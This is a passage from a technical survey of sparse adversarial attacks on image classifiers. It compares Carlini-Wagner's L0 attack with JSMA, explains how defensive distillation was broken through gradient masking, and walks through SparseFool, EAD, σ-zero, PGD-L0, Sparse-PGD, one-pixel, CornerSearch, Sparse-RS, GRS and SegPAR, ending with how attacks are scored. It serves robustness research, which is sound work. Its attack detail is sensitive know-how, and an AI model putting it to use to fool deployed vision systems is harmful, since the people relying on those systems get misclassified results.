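This score depends on the pixel's brightness but not on the network. A pixel raised from 0 to 0.5 scores 0.25, while one raised from 0 to 0.99 scores 0.04 because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks near white. The code would freeze the second pixel first, although it changed almost twice as much. Later L2 runs can partly make up for a bad choice by readjusting the other pixels. Carlini and Wagner found that ranking pixels by the size of the change alone gave worse results than their intended score, so an attack that followed the paper's description might need to change fewer pixels than the published code does.

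### The 2017 comparison

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report results for the easiest wrong label (best case), a random wrong label (average case) and the hardest wrong label (worst case). They set no limit on the number of changes and compared their attack with JSMA-Z and with JSMA-F, which uses probabilities. The table gives average L0 distances.

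| Dataset and target | Carlini-Wagner L0 | JSMA-Z | JSMA-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best case | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, average case | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, worst case | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, best case | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, average case | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, worst case | 24 | 150 | 240 |

All the attacks succeeded every time, except in the MNIST worst case, where JSMA-Z succeeded 98% of the time. Its average of 180 excludes the failures, so it probably makes the attack look better than it is.

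JSMA's disadvantage grows with the difficulty of the target. On MNIST, JSMA-Z needed 2.4 times as many changes as the Carlini-Wagner attack for the easiest target and 5.5 times as many for the hardest. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 3.4 to 6.3. JSMA never undoes a change, so early mistakes may do more harm in a long search than in a short one, but Carlini and Wagner did not test this.

Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image, which the network classified as a 1, and searched for the fewest changes that would make the network classify it as each digit. In an earlier version of this experiment with JSMA, people could clearly recognise 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results. With the new attack, no digits were recognisable.

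The CIFAR-10 figures could count either pixels or channel values. The comparison is least favorable to the new attack if JSMA's figures count channel values and the new attack's count pixels, so that only JSMA's are divided by three. JSMA-Z's averages then become 6.7, 19.3 and 50, which are still higher than the new attack's 5.9, 13 and 24 for all three kinds of target. JSMA-F's averages on CIFAR-10 are higher than JSMA-Z's.

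The size of the advantage is much less certain. In the average case, JSMA-Z needed about 4.5 times as many changes when counted in the published unit, but the ratio could be as low as 1.5 in the other unit. For the easiest target, the ratio could fall from 3.4 to 1.1. This uncertainty doesn't affect the MNIST ratios.

### How JSMA came to score zero on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly. Trying all 1,000 classes as targets would have taken a lot of computation, so they tried 100 random targets per image to approximate the easiest and hardest ones. Their attack always succeeded, with an average of 48 changes for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest. The table lists both versions of JSMA at 0% success.

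That zero reflects their judgement that the pair search required too much computation. They report no completed runs, so the result doesn't show how many changes JSMA would need with enough computing time.

The first version of the paper also lists targeted JSMA at 0% on ImageNet, but it includes results for an untargeted version, which Carlini and Wagner modified to accept any wrong label. Untargeted JSMA succeeded on 95% of images and changed 109 pixels on average, while their own untargeted attack succeeded on all of them and changed 45.5 on average. JSMA's pixel counts had a standard deviation of 246, more than twice their average, so a minority of very hard images must have raised the average a lot.

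A footnote in the first version specifies pixel counts. If Carlini and Wagner followed it for both attacks, theirs changed fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack, 45.5 compared with 109. Their attack could still have changed more channel values, because each pixel has three channels and 109 is less than three times 45.5.

Carlini and Wagner also observe that ImageNet attacks change a smaller share of the image than MNIST attacks. For a random target, the shares were at most 0.5% on ImageNet and 2% on MNIST. For the hardest target, the MNIST share was 4.2%, and the comparison depends on whether the 5,200 changes on ImageNet are pixels (5.8% of the image) or channel values (1.9%).

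### Other differences between the two versions

The first version used different MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reported only one result for each attack, with a random target. The table compares these results with the average-case results from 2017. Success rates below 100% are in brackets.

| Dataset | New attack, 2016 | JSMA, 2016 | New attack, 2017 | JSMA-Z, 2017 | JSMA-F, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
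| MNIST | 22.3 | 35 (97%) | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.15 | 21.1 (99%) | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| ImageNet | 93.7 | none (0%) | 410 | none (0%) | none (0%) |

The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack needed fewer changes in every comparison with a measured JSMA result, so its advantage doesn't depend on one pair of networks, but the size of that advantage varies. On MNIST, JSMA needed 1.6 times as many changes in 2016 and 2.8 or 3.5 times as many in 2017.

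The 2016 MNIST ratio is the least reliable because Carlini and Wagner took JSMA's figure of 35 changed pixels from earlier work instead of running the attack themselves. That figure matches the 4.45% of pixels reported in the original JSMA paper, which was an average over all attempts, including failed ones, on a different network. The ratio therefore compares results from two networks, averaged in two different ways. For the 2017 version, Carlini and Wagner ran JSMA on their own networks.

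The increase on ImageNet from 93.7 to 410 is harder to explain. Both versions attacked Inception v3 with random targets. A switch from pixels to channel values could raise the average to at most 281, so something else must have changed. The 2017 test included only images that the network initially classified correctly, and the attack's settings may have differed.

### Defensive distillation

The comparison had practical consequences because researchers had used JSMA to judge a defence called defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed this training method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It adapts distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the probabilities of a larger one, but uses two networks of the same size.

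The method modifies softmax by dividing the logits by a temperature T:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

Ordinary softmax has a temperature of T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 20, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. These probabilities become the labels for a second network, which the defender trains at the same temperature. For a badly written 7, the label might be 60% for 7 and 40% for 1. The defender then resets the temperature to 1 and deploys the second network. Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to produce a smoother network, whose output would change less when an attacker altered the input.

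They tested this by running JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 900 attempts per network. The attack could change at most 112 input values. The table gives its success rate at some of the temperatures they tried.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
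| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, the attack reached about four of its 900 MNIST targets. Distillation lowered accuracy on normal images by at most 1.37 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also cut the MNIST success rate of the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small amount, from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

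The 2015 paper also reports that distillation raised the "average minimum" share of inputs an attacker had to change, from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST. An attack can't measure a minimum in this way. 14.08% of an MNIST image's 784 pixels is about 110, just below the limit of 112 at which JSMA stopped, so the figure mostly reflects that limit.

### Why JSMA fails on distilled networks

The second network is trained with its logits divided by T before softmax, so it learns to produce logits about T times their usual size. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, these large logits enter softmax undivided. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

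A large gap between logits can stop JSMA-F, the version of the saliency-map attack that Papernot and colleagues used in their tests. If the leading logit is 200 above another, softmax gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format these programs use is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The derivatives also become zero, so the attack can't use them to rank pixels.

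JSMA-Z doesn't use softmax, so its derivatives don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner argue that it fails because it gives all competing logits equal weight, and that distillation worsens this weakness by enlarging the logits.

That explanation can't be complete. If distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, both factors in JSMA-Z's score would also be 100 times larger. Their signs, the ranking of the pixel pairs and the network's answers would stay the same, so JSMA-Z would choose the same pixels and succeed just as often. Distillation must therefore also change how the logits vary relative to one another.

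### A repaired JSMA

Before introducing their new attacks, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation with a modified JSMA in a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T before applying softmax, which restored the derivatives to a usable size. They also replaced the product in the saliency score with a difference and chose one pixel at a time.

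On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, this attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner say this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

Choosing single pixels instead of pairs did not lower the success rate, because the new score ranks pixels by the derivative of the target's probability, as JSMA-F does, so the best pair is the two best single pixels. Carlini and Wagner later reported a sharp drop in success without the pair search, but this result therefore doesn't apply to every version of JSMA. However, the repaired version was tested only on MNIST.

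### The new attack on distilled networks

For the 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner distilled their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at T = 100. Both versions of JSMA failed on these networks, while their L0 attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the new attack's average L0 distances.

| Dataset and target | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best case | 8.5 | 10 |
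| MNIST, average case | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, worst case | 33 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, best case | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, average case | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, worst case | 24 | 29 |

Distillation raised the averages by 9% to 25%. The minimum distances may have grown a little, or the attack may have searched less efficiently on the distilled networks. Either way, the apparent gain of nearly tenfold on MNIST under JSMA was an artefact of that method. The first version of the paper reported a larger increase on MNIST, from 22.3 to 31.4 changes, also with 100% success.

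Carlini and Wagner repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. JSMA's success again fell quickly as the temperature rose. The average distance found by their L2 attack had almost no relation to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05 over the range T = 1 to T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner also fooled a distilled network without using its gradients. They created adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network with the L2 attack, using a large κ so that the wrong label scored far above the others, and tested them on the distilled network. At κ = 40, essentially all of these examples fooled it. When examples were transferred between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough.

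Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could evade defensive distillation. They attributed its earlier success to gradient masking, in which a defence removes the gradients an attack relies on without making the network less prone to error. Their revised method keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. They tested it on MNIST with JSMA, the fast gradient method and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work, but not with Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. They measured the changes in L2 distance, so their results don't show how few pixels an attacker would need to change.

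## Later ways of searching for few changes

The saliency-map attack gradually adds pixels to the set it changes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack gradually removes them. Most later attacks search in other ways. Some replace the L0 distance with a function that gradient descent can minimise. Others take ordinary gradient steps and then undo all but k of the changes, or start from a heavily altered image and work back towards the original. Some use no gradients and instead test many candidate changes on the classifier.

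### Replacing L0 with L1

The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all changes. It falls whenever a change shrinks, so gradient methods can minimise it, and doing so tends to leave most inputs unchanged. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 2, and an attacker can lower it through two inputs with weights of 4 and 3. Removing the margin takes a change of 0.5 to the first input alone, or 0.67 to the second alone. Any mixture has an L1 distance between these two, so minimising the L1 distance changes only the first input. Minimising the L2 distance would instead change both, by 0.32 and 0.24.

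But the smallest L1 distance doesn't always mean the fewest changes, because input values must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin is 1 and the attacker can change three inputs.

| Input | Weight | Room to move | Largest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker minimizes the L1 distance by moving A and B as far as they can go and C by 0.05. That brings the margin to zero with a total change of 0.25, spread over three inputs. Moving C alone by 0.5 also brings the margin to zero, and it changes only one input but doubles the L1 distance.

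*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) minimises L1 distance by treating the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, as locally flat. It first runs DeepFool, a fast L2 attack, to find a nearby image just across the boundary. At that image it computes the gradient of the new class's logit minus the original class's, which gives each input value a weight, as in a linear classifier. It then changes the value with the largest weight by enough to reach the flat boundary. If that value reaches black or white before then, the attack moves on to the value with the next largest weight. Once it reaches the flat boundary, it runs the network, and if the label hasn't changed, it repeats the procedure from the new image.

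In the example above, SparseFool would change A, then B, then C. It would find the smallest L1 distance but miss the solution that needs only one change.

Attacks must still respect the limits on pixel values. Modas and colleagues first tried a version of DeepFool that minimised L1 distance without any limits. It fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values were outside the valid range. After they clipped these values, only 13% of the images still fooled the network.

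Real boundaries curve, so an image that reaches the flat approximation may not have crossed the true boundary. SparseFool therefore has a setting, λ, that controls how far past the boundary it aims. The attack makes the fewest changes when λ is 1. Larger values lead to more changes, but the attack succeeds more often and takes fewer rounds.

The elastic-net attack starts from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack instead. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an L1 term to its objective:

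c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here f is the same logit difference as before, and β sets the weight of the L1 term. With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. In each round, the elastic-net attack takes a gradient step on the first and last terms, then handles the L1 term by resetting every change no larger than β to exactly zero and shrinking every larger change by β. With β at 0.01, changes of 0.3, 0.05 and −0.004 become 0.29, 0.04 and 0.

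The L2 term alone would rarely produce exact zeros, because its pull toward zero is proportional to the size of the change. The L1 term pulls equally hard on a change of 0.004 and one of 0.3.

The attack returns the successful image it found with the smallest L1 distance or, under another setting, the smallest combination of the L1 and L2 terms. Neither setting counts how many values changed, so the attack can reject an image with fewer changes if those changes are larger.

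Limiting the L1 distance guarantees even less. A distance of about 12 can come from changing 12 channel values from minimum to maximum, or from changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level. Zhong and Liu point to earlier work in which a strong attack with an L1 limit fooled networks with changes that were not sparse at all.

The search method also affects how many input values an attack changes. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an L1 attack, L1-APGD, with a different algorithm that uses the Lp distance at p = 1.01, which is almost the same as L1. On most models L1-APGD changed more input values, although another measure of sparsity rated L1-APGD the sparser of the two.

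### Smoothing the count

L1 gives a large change more weight than a small one, whereas L0 counts them equally. A smooth function can approximate L0 more closely than L1 does by levelling off as a change grows. Cinà and colleagues use such a function in σ-zero, the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) with σ = 0.001. The table shows how much a single change of a given size adds to this sum and how steeply the sum rises at that size.

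| Size of change | Added to the sum | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.989 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

The slope shows how strongly gradient descent pulls a change back towards zero. The pull is weak at 0.3, which already counts as almost a full change, so making a large change larger barely raises the count. The pull is much stronger at 0.01, even though it weakens below about 0.02 and disappears at zero. Small changes therefore shrink without quite reaching zero.

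A hundred changes of 0.01 add about 9 to the sum, although their L0 distance is 100. An attack that minimised the sum alone could therefore return the hundred small changes instead of ten changes of 0.3, which add 9.9.

The reset described earlier, which sets every change below a threshold to zero after each gradient step, prevents this. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises by up to 0.01 after a step that fools the network, and falls by the same amount after one that doesn't. If the hundred tiny changes were what fooled the network, the reset removes all of them and the network classifies the image correctly again. It would take at least 29 failed steps in a row for the threshold to fall low enough to keep them. In the meantime, the attack can enlarge the few changes that lower the margin most.

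The threshold can also remove larger changes. Suppose the network misclassifies an input with changes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35. After at least six successful steps, the threshold passes 0.35 and the attack drops the third change. If the other two still cause a misclassification, the attack has a new best result. If they don't, the threshold falls and the attack can change the third value again. By contrast, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack freezes a pixel permanently.

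The full objective adds the smooth count, divided by the number of input values, to a loss that depends on the margin. This loss is zero once the network misclassifies the input, so the attack lowers the margin until it succeeds and then focuses on reducing the count. It doesn't need a constant c to balance the two goals, so there is no search for a good value of c.

Before each step, σ-zero also rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1 or −1. The first step has size 1, enough to take any value to black or white. Inputs whose derivatives are less than 30% of the largest move by less than 0.3, so the threshold resets them at once. The first step therefore leaves only a limited set of inputs changed, and later, steadily smaller steps refine that set.

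Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use another smooth count in an attack named ATOS. Each channel value adds

1 − exp(−δᵢ² / 2σ²)

With σ at 0.05, changes of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01 add 1.00, 0.86 and 0.02. This version has the advantage of counting pixels as easily as channel values. If we replace δᵢ² with the sum of a pixel's three squared changes, the pixel adds at most 1, however many of its channels change. A pixel whose channels all change by 0.3 then counts as 1 instead of 3. Heshmati and colleagues apply the same formula to overlapping blocks of pixels, which encourages the changes to form patches.

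### Undoing all but k changes

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alternates between a gradient step and a projection, which moves the result to the nearest allowed image. For L0 distance, the allowed images differ from the original in at most k pixels. Croce and Hein worked out how to find the nearest one exactly, and their attack, PGD-L0, does this after every gradient step.

Let x be the original image, y the result of the gradient step and z the same result with every value clipped to between 0 and 1. The gain of pixel i is

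φᵢ = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² − Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ)²

where j runs over the three channels. The gain measures how much closer to y the attack gets by changing the pixel instead of leaving it alone. PGD-L0 keeps the k pixels with the largest gains and restores all the others. The next table works this out for two greyscale pixels.

| Pixel | Original | After the step | After clipping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
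| A | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 − 0 = 0.16 |

The gradient step moved A further, but most of that movement went beyond white. With a budget of one pixel, PGD-L0 keeps B.

The fast minimum-norm attack, or FMN, handles this less carefully. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for four distances, including L0. For L0, it keeps the values with the largest changes and clips them only afterwards. In the example, it would keep A and then cut its change from 0.6 to 0.1.

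FMN's main idea is to adjust the budget, which PGD-L0 keeps fixed, before each gradient step. Until the attack first succeeds, FMN uses the margin and the gradient to estimate how many more changes it needs. After that, it lowers the budget by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the network and raises it whenever the image doesn't. For example, if the percentage is 5%, a success with 40 changes lowers the budget to 38. The percentage shrinks over time, so the budget settles near the smallest number of changes with which the attack can succeed.

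PGD-L0 easily gets stuck with a poor set of pixels. In each round, the projection restores every unselected pixel to its original value, while the selected pixels keep the changes they have built up. An unselected pixel can therefore enter the set only if its change in a single step exceeds the total change to one of the selected pixels.

Sparse-PGD, by Zhong and Liu, avoids this by storing where to change the image separately from how much. It writes the change as

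δ = p × m

where p holds a possible change for every channel of every pixel, and the mask m is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

Suppose the budget is two pixels and four pixels have scores of 1.2, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5. The attack changes the first two. Gradient updates might raise the third pixel's score to 0.25 after one step and 0.31 after a few more, and it would then replace the second. PGD-L0 would have discarded this gradual progress after every step.

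Each round updates both parts. The stored changes p move by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the network's loss. A pixel's score rises if its stored change, multiplied by the gradient, indicates a higher loss. The attack can still stall, because small shifts in the scores often leave the same pixels selected. If the selection stays the same for three rounds and the network still classifies the image correctly, Sparse-PGD gives all the scores new random values.

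The attack can update the stored changes of only the selected pixels or of all pixels. Updating by the exact gradient changes only the selected ones, because the gradient is zero for the rest, so a newly selected pixel may start with an unsuitable colour. Updating the stored changes of all pixels by the same fixed amount prepares pixels before the attack selects them, but the update no longer matches the image that the network receives. Zhong and Liu found that the two versions succeed on different images. They run both, together with the black-box attack Sparse-RS, in a combination named sparse-AutoAttack.

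### Following the boundary

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack, starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original. It finds the decision boundary between the two images and follows it towards the original. The gradient attacks described so far start at or near the original image, where the classifier is confident and its gradient may be useless.

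We can trace this on the linear classifier from the discussion of minimum distance. Its margin is 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 0.6, which equals 3 at the original input (0.5, 0.25, 0.9). Suppose the attack starts from (0, 1, 0), where the margin is −1.4.

| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Margin | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.4 | 3 |
| On the boundary | 0.159 | 0.761 | 0.286 | 0 | 3 |
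| After moving along it | 0.006 | 0.761 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |

The attack finds the boundary by blending the two inputs and repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the inputs. The blend still differs from the original in all three values, and a blend of two photographs would differ in almost every pixel. The attack then restores x₃ to 0.9, which would raise the margin by 0.61, and compensates by lowering x₁. This leaves two changed values, the minimum for this input.

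A network's boundary is curved, so the attack has to move in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient of the logit difference and treats the boundary as flat nearby. It then minimizes the L0 distance over images that lie on this flat boundary, have valid pixel values and are within a set radius of the current image. That radius, the trust region, is the main setting a user has to choose.

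The starting point matters because the attack takes only small steps that reduce the distance. A boundary can have many places where no such step exists, and different starts lead to different stopping points. Brendel and colleagues started from the closest image in the dataset, by L2 distance, that the classifier labeled differently. They repeated each attack five times and kept the best result. In their tests with L2 and L∞, making only one attempt with a single setting gave results 15% to 19% worse.

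The attack can't begin without a valid starting point. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one CIFAR-10 network without supplying one, it produced an adversarial example for only about 15% of the images, compared with all of them when they supplied starting images from the dataset. But a supplied start can also be a bad one, and on one of their MNIST networks it raised the median number of changes from 18 to 89.

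### Searching without gradients

An attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs can't compute an input gradient, but can still test candidate changes directly. Direct testing also helps L0 attacks in general, because it measures the true effect of a large change instead of predicting it from a small one.

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) asked how often changing a single pixel is enough to fool a network. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take almost 17 million colours, which gives about 17 billion possible changes. They searched these with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and combines them to make new ones.

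A candidate for one pixel is a list of five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. For each of them it makes a child from three other candidates by adding half the difference between the second and the third to the first. (Su and colleagues say they use the usual formula, but they print a plus sign where it has a minus.)

| Candidate | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
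|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Second | 14 | 20 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Third | 8 | 16 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Child | 13 | 14 | 220 | 80 | 10 |

The attack applies each child to the image and reads the class probabilities. A child replaces its parent only if it does better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability. Because each child competes only with its parent, the search can explore several promising regions of the image at once. Candidates differ widely at first, so children land far apart. As the population gathers around good solutions, these differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

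The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 tests. On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues also stopped it once the target class had a probability above 50%. To change three or five pixels, they represented each candidate with 15 or 25 numbers, respectively.

CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, is more systematic. It changes one pixel at a time, testing each of the eight colours in which each channel is either fully on or fully off. This takes 8,192 tests for a CIFAR-10 image. If any of these changes fools the classifier, the attack ends.

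Otherwise CornerSearch ranks the changes by how far each one moved the classifier towards a wrong label, and then tests random combinations of the best N. It starts with pairs and increases the number of changes until a combination works. The change in position i of the ranking has a probability of

(2N − 2i + 1) / N²

of being the next one in the combination. With N = 100, the best change has a probability of 1.99% and the last a probability of 0.01%. Three quarters of the draws come from the top half.

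This randomness lets CornerSearch find some combinations that a step-by-step attack misses. In an earlier example with five inputs, raising *a* and *b* together fooled the classifier, but neither had any effect alone, so they would rank last. With N = 5, about one in a hundred of the pairs drawn would still be *a* and *b*, so a few hundred draws would probably find them. With N = 3, the attack would never try that pair.

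The first stage takes many tests for large images. A 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph needs 401,408 tests before the attack tries its first pair. Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, leaves this stage out. It picks k pixels at random and gives each of them one of the eight extreme colours. In every round it replaces some of the selected pixels with random new ones in random colours, and it keeps the change only if the loss falls.

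The attack exchanges fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. The same five-input example shows why large exchanges are useful early. Suppose the budget is two, every selected input is set to 1, and the attack has selected *c* and *d*, which gives a margin of 0.2. Exchanging one of them for *a* or *b* raises the margin to 0.6, so the attack rejects that exchange. It can reach *a* and *b*, which give a margin of −1, only by exchanging both inputs at once. An attack that made only single exchanges from the start could get stuck at *c* and *d*.

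Rejecting bad exchanges makes a blind search practical. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares two blind attacks in a simple model. The image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and an attack with a budget of 20 pixels succeeds once it has selected ten of the helpful ones. An attack that keeps every random selection it tries would succeed about once in 70 million steps. One that makes single exchanges and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps. The model assumes that the effects of pixels add up, so it excludes traps like the one above.

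### Combining gradients with trial and error

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), an attack that combines features of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. GRS uses the gradient, as Sparse-PGD does, to choose which pixels to exchange, while Sparse-RS chooses pixels without gradient information. GRS then keeps an exchange only if it lowers the margin. Sparse-RS also checks every step, but Sparse-PGD keeps them all, including harmful ones.

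GRS starts with k random pixels. For each unselected pixel, it uses the gradient to estimate how much the margin would fall if the pixel took its most damaging colour. For example, if a greyscale pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and a derivative of −3, turning it white should lower the margin by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. GRS estimates in the same way how much each selected pixel's current change lowers the margin.

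It then randomly draws the pixels to add and remove, with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score beats the average. A lower temperature T makes the attack follow the ranking more closely. A pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 4, and 55 times as likely at T = 1.

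GRS uses a temperature of 4 for adding pixels and 1 for removing them, because the gradient predicts the effect of removing a pixel better than the effect of adding one. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attack, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel but at most 0.12 for adding one. Lowering the temperature for adding pixels makes GRS follow the predicted ranking more closely. On one ImageNet network, lowering it from 4 to 1 raised the share of images that GRS failed to break from 7.4% to 13.0%.

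GRS also uses the gradient to choose the colour of a new pixel. It sets each channel fully on or fully off, whichever should lower the margin. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, this method picked the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

When GRS rejects an exchange, the image and its gradient don't change, so the attack could keep selecting the same few pixels. GRS therefore excludes the pixels it has just tried until it accepts an exchange or runs out of pixels to try.

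Of these choices, checking the true margin matters most. Without that check, GRS kept every exchange, and the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. The gradient's contribution is harder to explain on two networks trained against Sparse-PGD. Its predictions for single pixels were misleading on both, yet GRS still clearly outperformed Sparse-RS on one of them.

Like Sparse-RS, GRS can get stuck where no small exchange helps. With an earlier version of the attack, two runs of 10,000 steps from different random starts beat a single run of 23,000 steps in 9 of 13 tests, with slightly less computation. This suggests that many failures come from a bad start rather than from stopping too soon.

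Another recent attack, *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026), learns where to search. It targets segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. It needs even less information than Sparse-RS because it uses only these labels, with no scores. A small neural network takes the region of one class at a time and proposes pixels within it to set to extreme colours. The network learns by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward for each attempt and adjusting its proposals to earn more.

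The choice of reward mattered. An earlier method, RFPAR, rewards every label that differs from the one in the previous round. Suppose an attempt makes 10 labels newly wrong, turns 8 wrong labels back to the original and changes 5 from one wrong label to another. RFPAR's reward counts all 23 changes, although the number of wrong labels has risen by only 2. SegPAR instead compares the labels with those of the original image, so its reward reflects only the net gain of 2.

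### What each attack needs

The attacks differ in the access they require and in whether they look for the fewest changes or work within a budget.

| Attack | Access | Type of search |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | White-box | Minimum-norm, using L1 |
| Elastic-net | White-box | Minimum-norm, using L1 and L2 |
| σ-zero | White-box | Minimum-norm |
| ATOS | White-box | Minimum-norm |
| PGD-L0 | White-box | Fixed-budget |
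| FMN | White-box | Minimum-norm |
| Sparse-PGD | White-box | Fixed-budget |
| Brendel-Bethge | White-box | Minimum-norm |
| One-pixel | Black-box, probabilities | Fixed-budget |
| CornerSearch | Black-box, scores | Minimum-norm |
| Sparse-RS | Black-box, scores | Fixed-budget |
| GRS | White-box | Fixed-budget |
| SegPAR | Black-box, labels only | Fixed-budget |

The two types of search are easy to convert into each other. Cinà and colleagues turned σ-zero into a fixed-budget attack by stopping it as soon as it found an adversarial example within the budget. In the other direction, Modas and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack with a budget of one and raised the budget until the attack succeeded.

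Trying every budget in turn is slow. Binary search would find the smallest successful budget between 1 and 100 in about seven runs, but only if an attack that succeeds with some number of changes also succeeds with any larger number. A perfect attack would meet this condition, but a random search may not, because it starts from different pixels for each budget.

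## The scores by which attacks are ranked

When researchers run a minimum-norm attack on a test set, they get an L0 distance for each image on which the attack fools the model and no distance for the rest. To rank attacks, they reduce these results to a single score, and which attack ranks first can depend on the score they choose.

### Three attacks, three winners

Suppose three attacks each try to fool the same network on the same five images, all of which the network classifies correctly at first.

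| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Image 3 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Image 4 | 20 | fails | 14 |
| Image 5 | 64 | fails | 40 |
| Mean over successes | 20 | 6.3 | 16.6 |
| Median, with failures as infinity | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Success rate at 10 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate at 50 | 80% | 60% | 100% |

B has by far the lowest mean, although A needs fewer changes than B on every image. B fails on the two hardest images, so its mean excludes them, while A's mean includes them.

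In their tests of σ-zero, Cinà and colleagues keep failures in the ranking by counting each one as an infinite distance and reporting the median, the middle value after sorting. A wins on this score. But the median doesn't depend on how large the values above it are, so A could need 640 changes on the fifth image, or fail on it, and its median would still be 8.

The success rate at k also counts failures, but the top-ranked attack can depend on k. A and B tie at a budget of 10, and C wins at 50. The median is the smallest budget at which the success rate reaches 50%.

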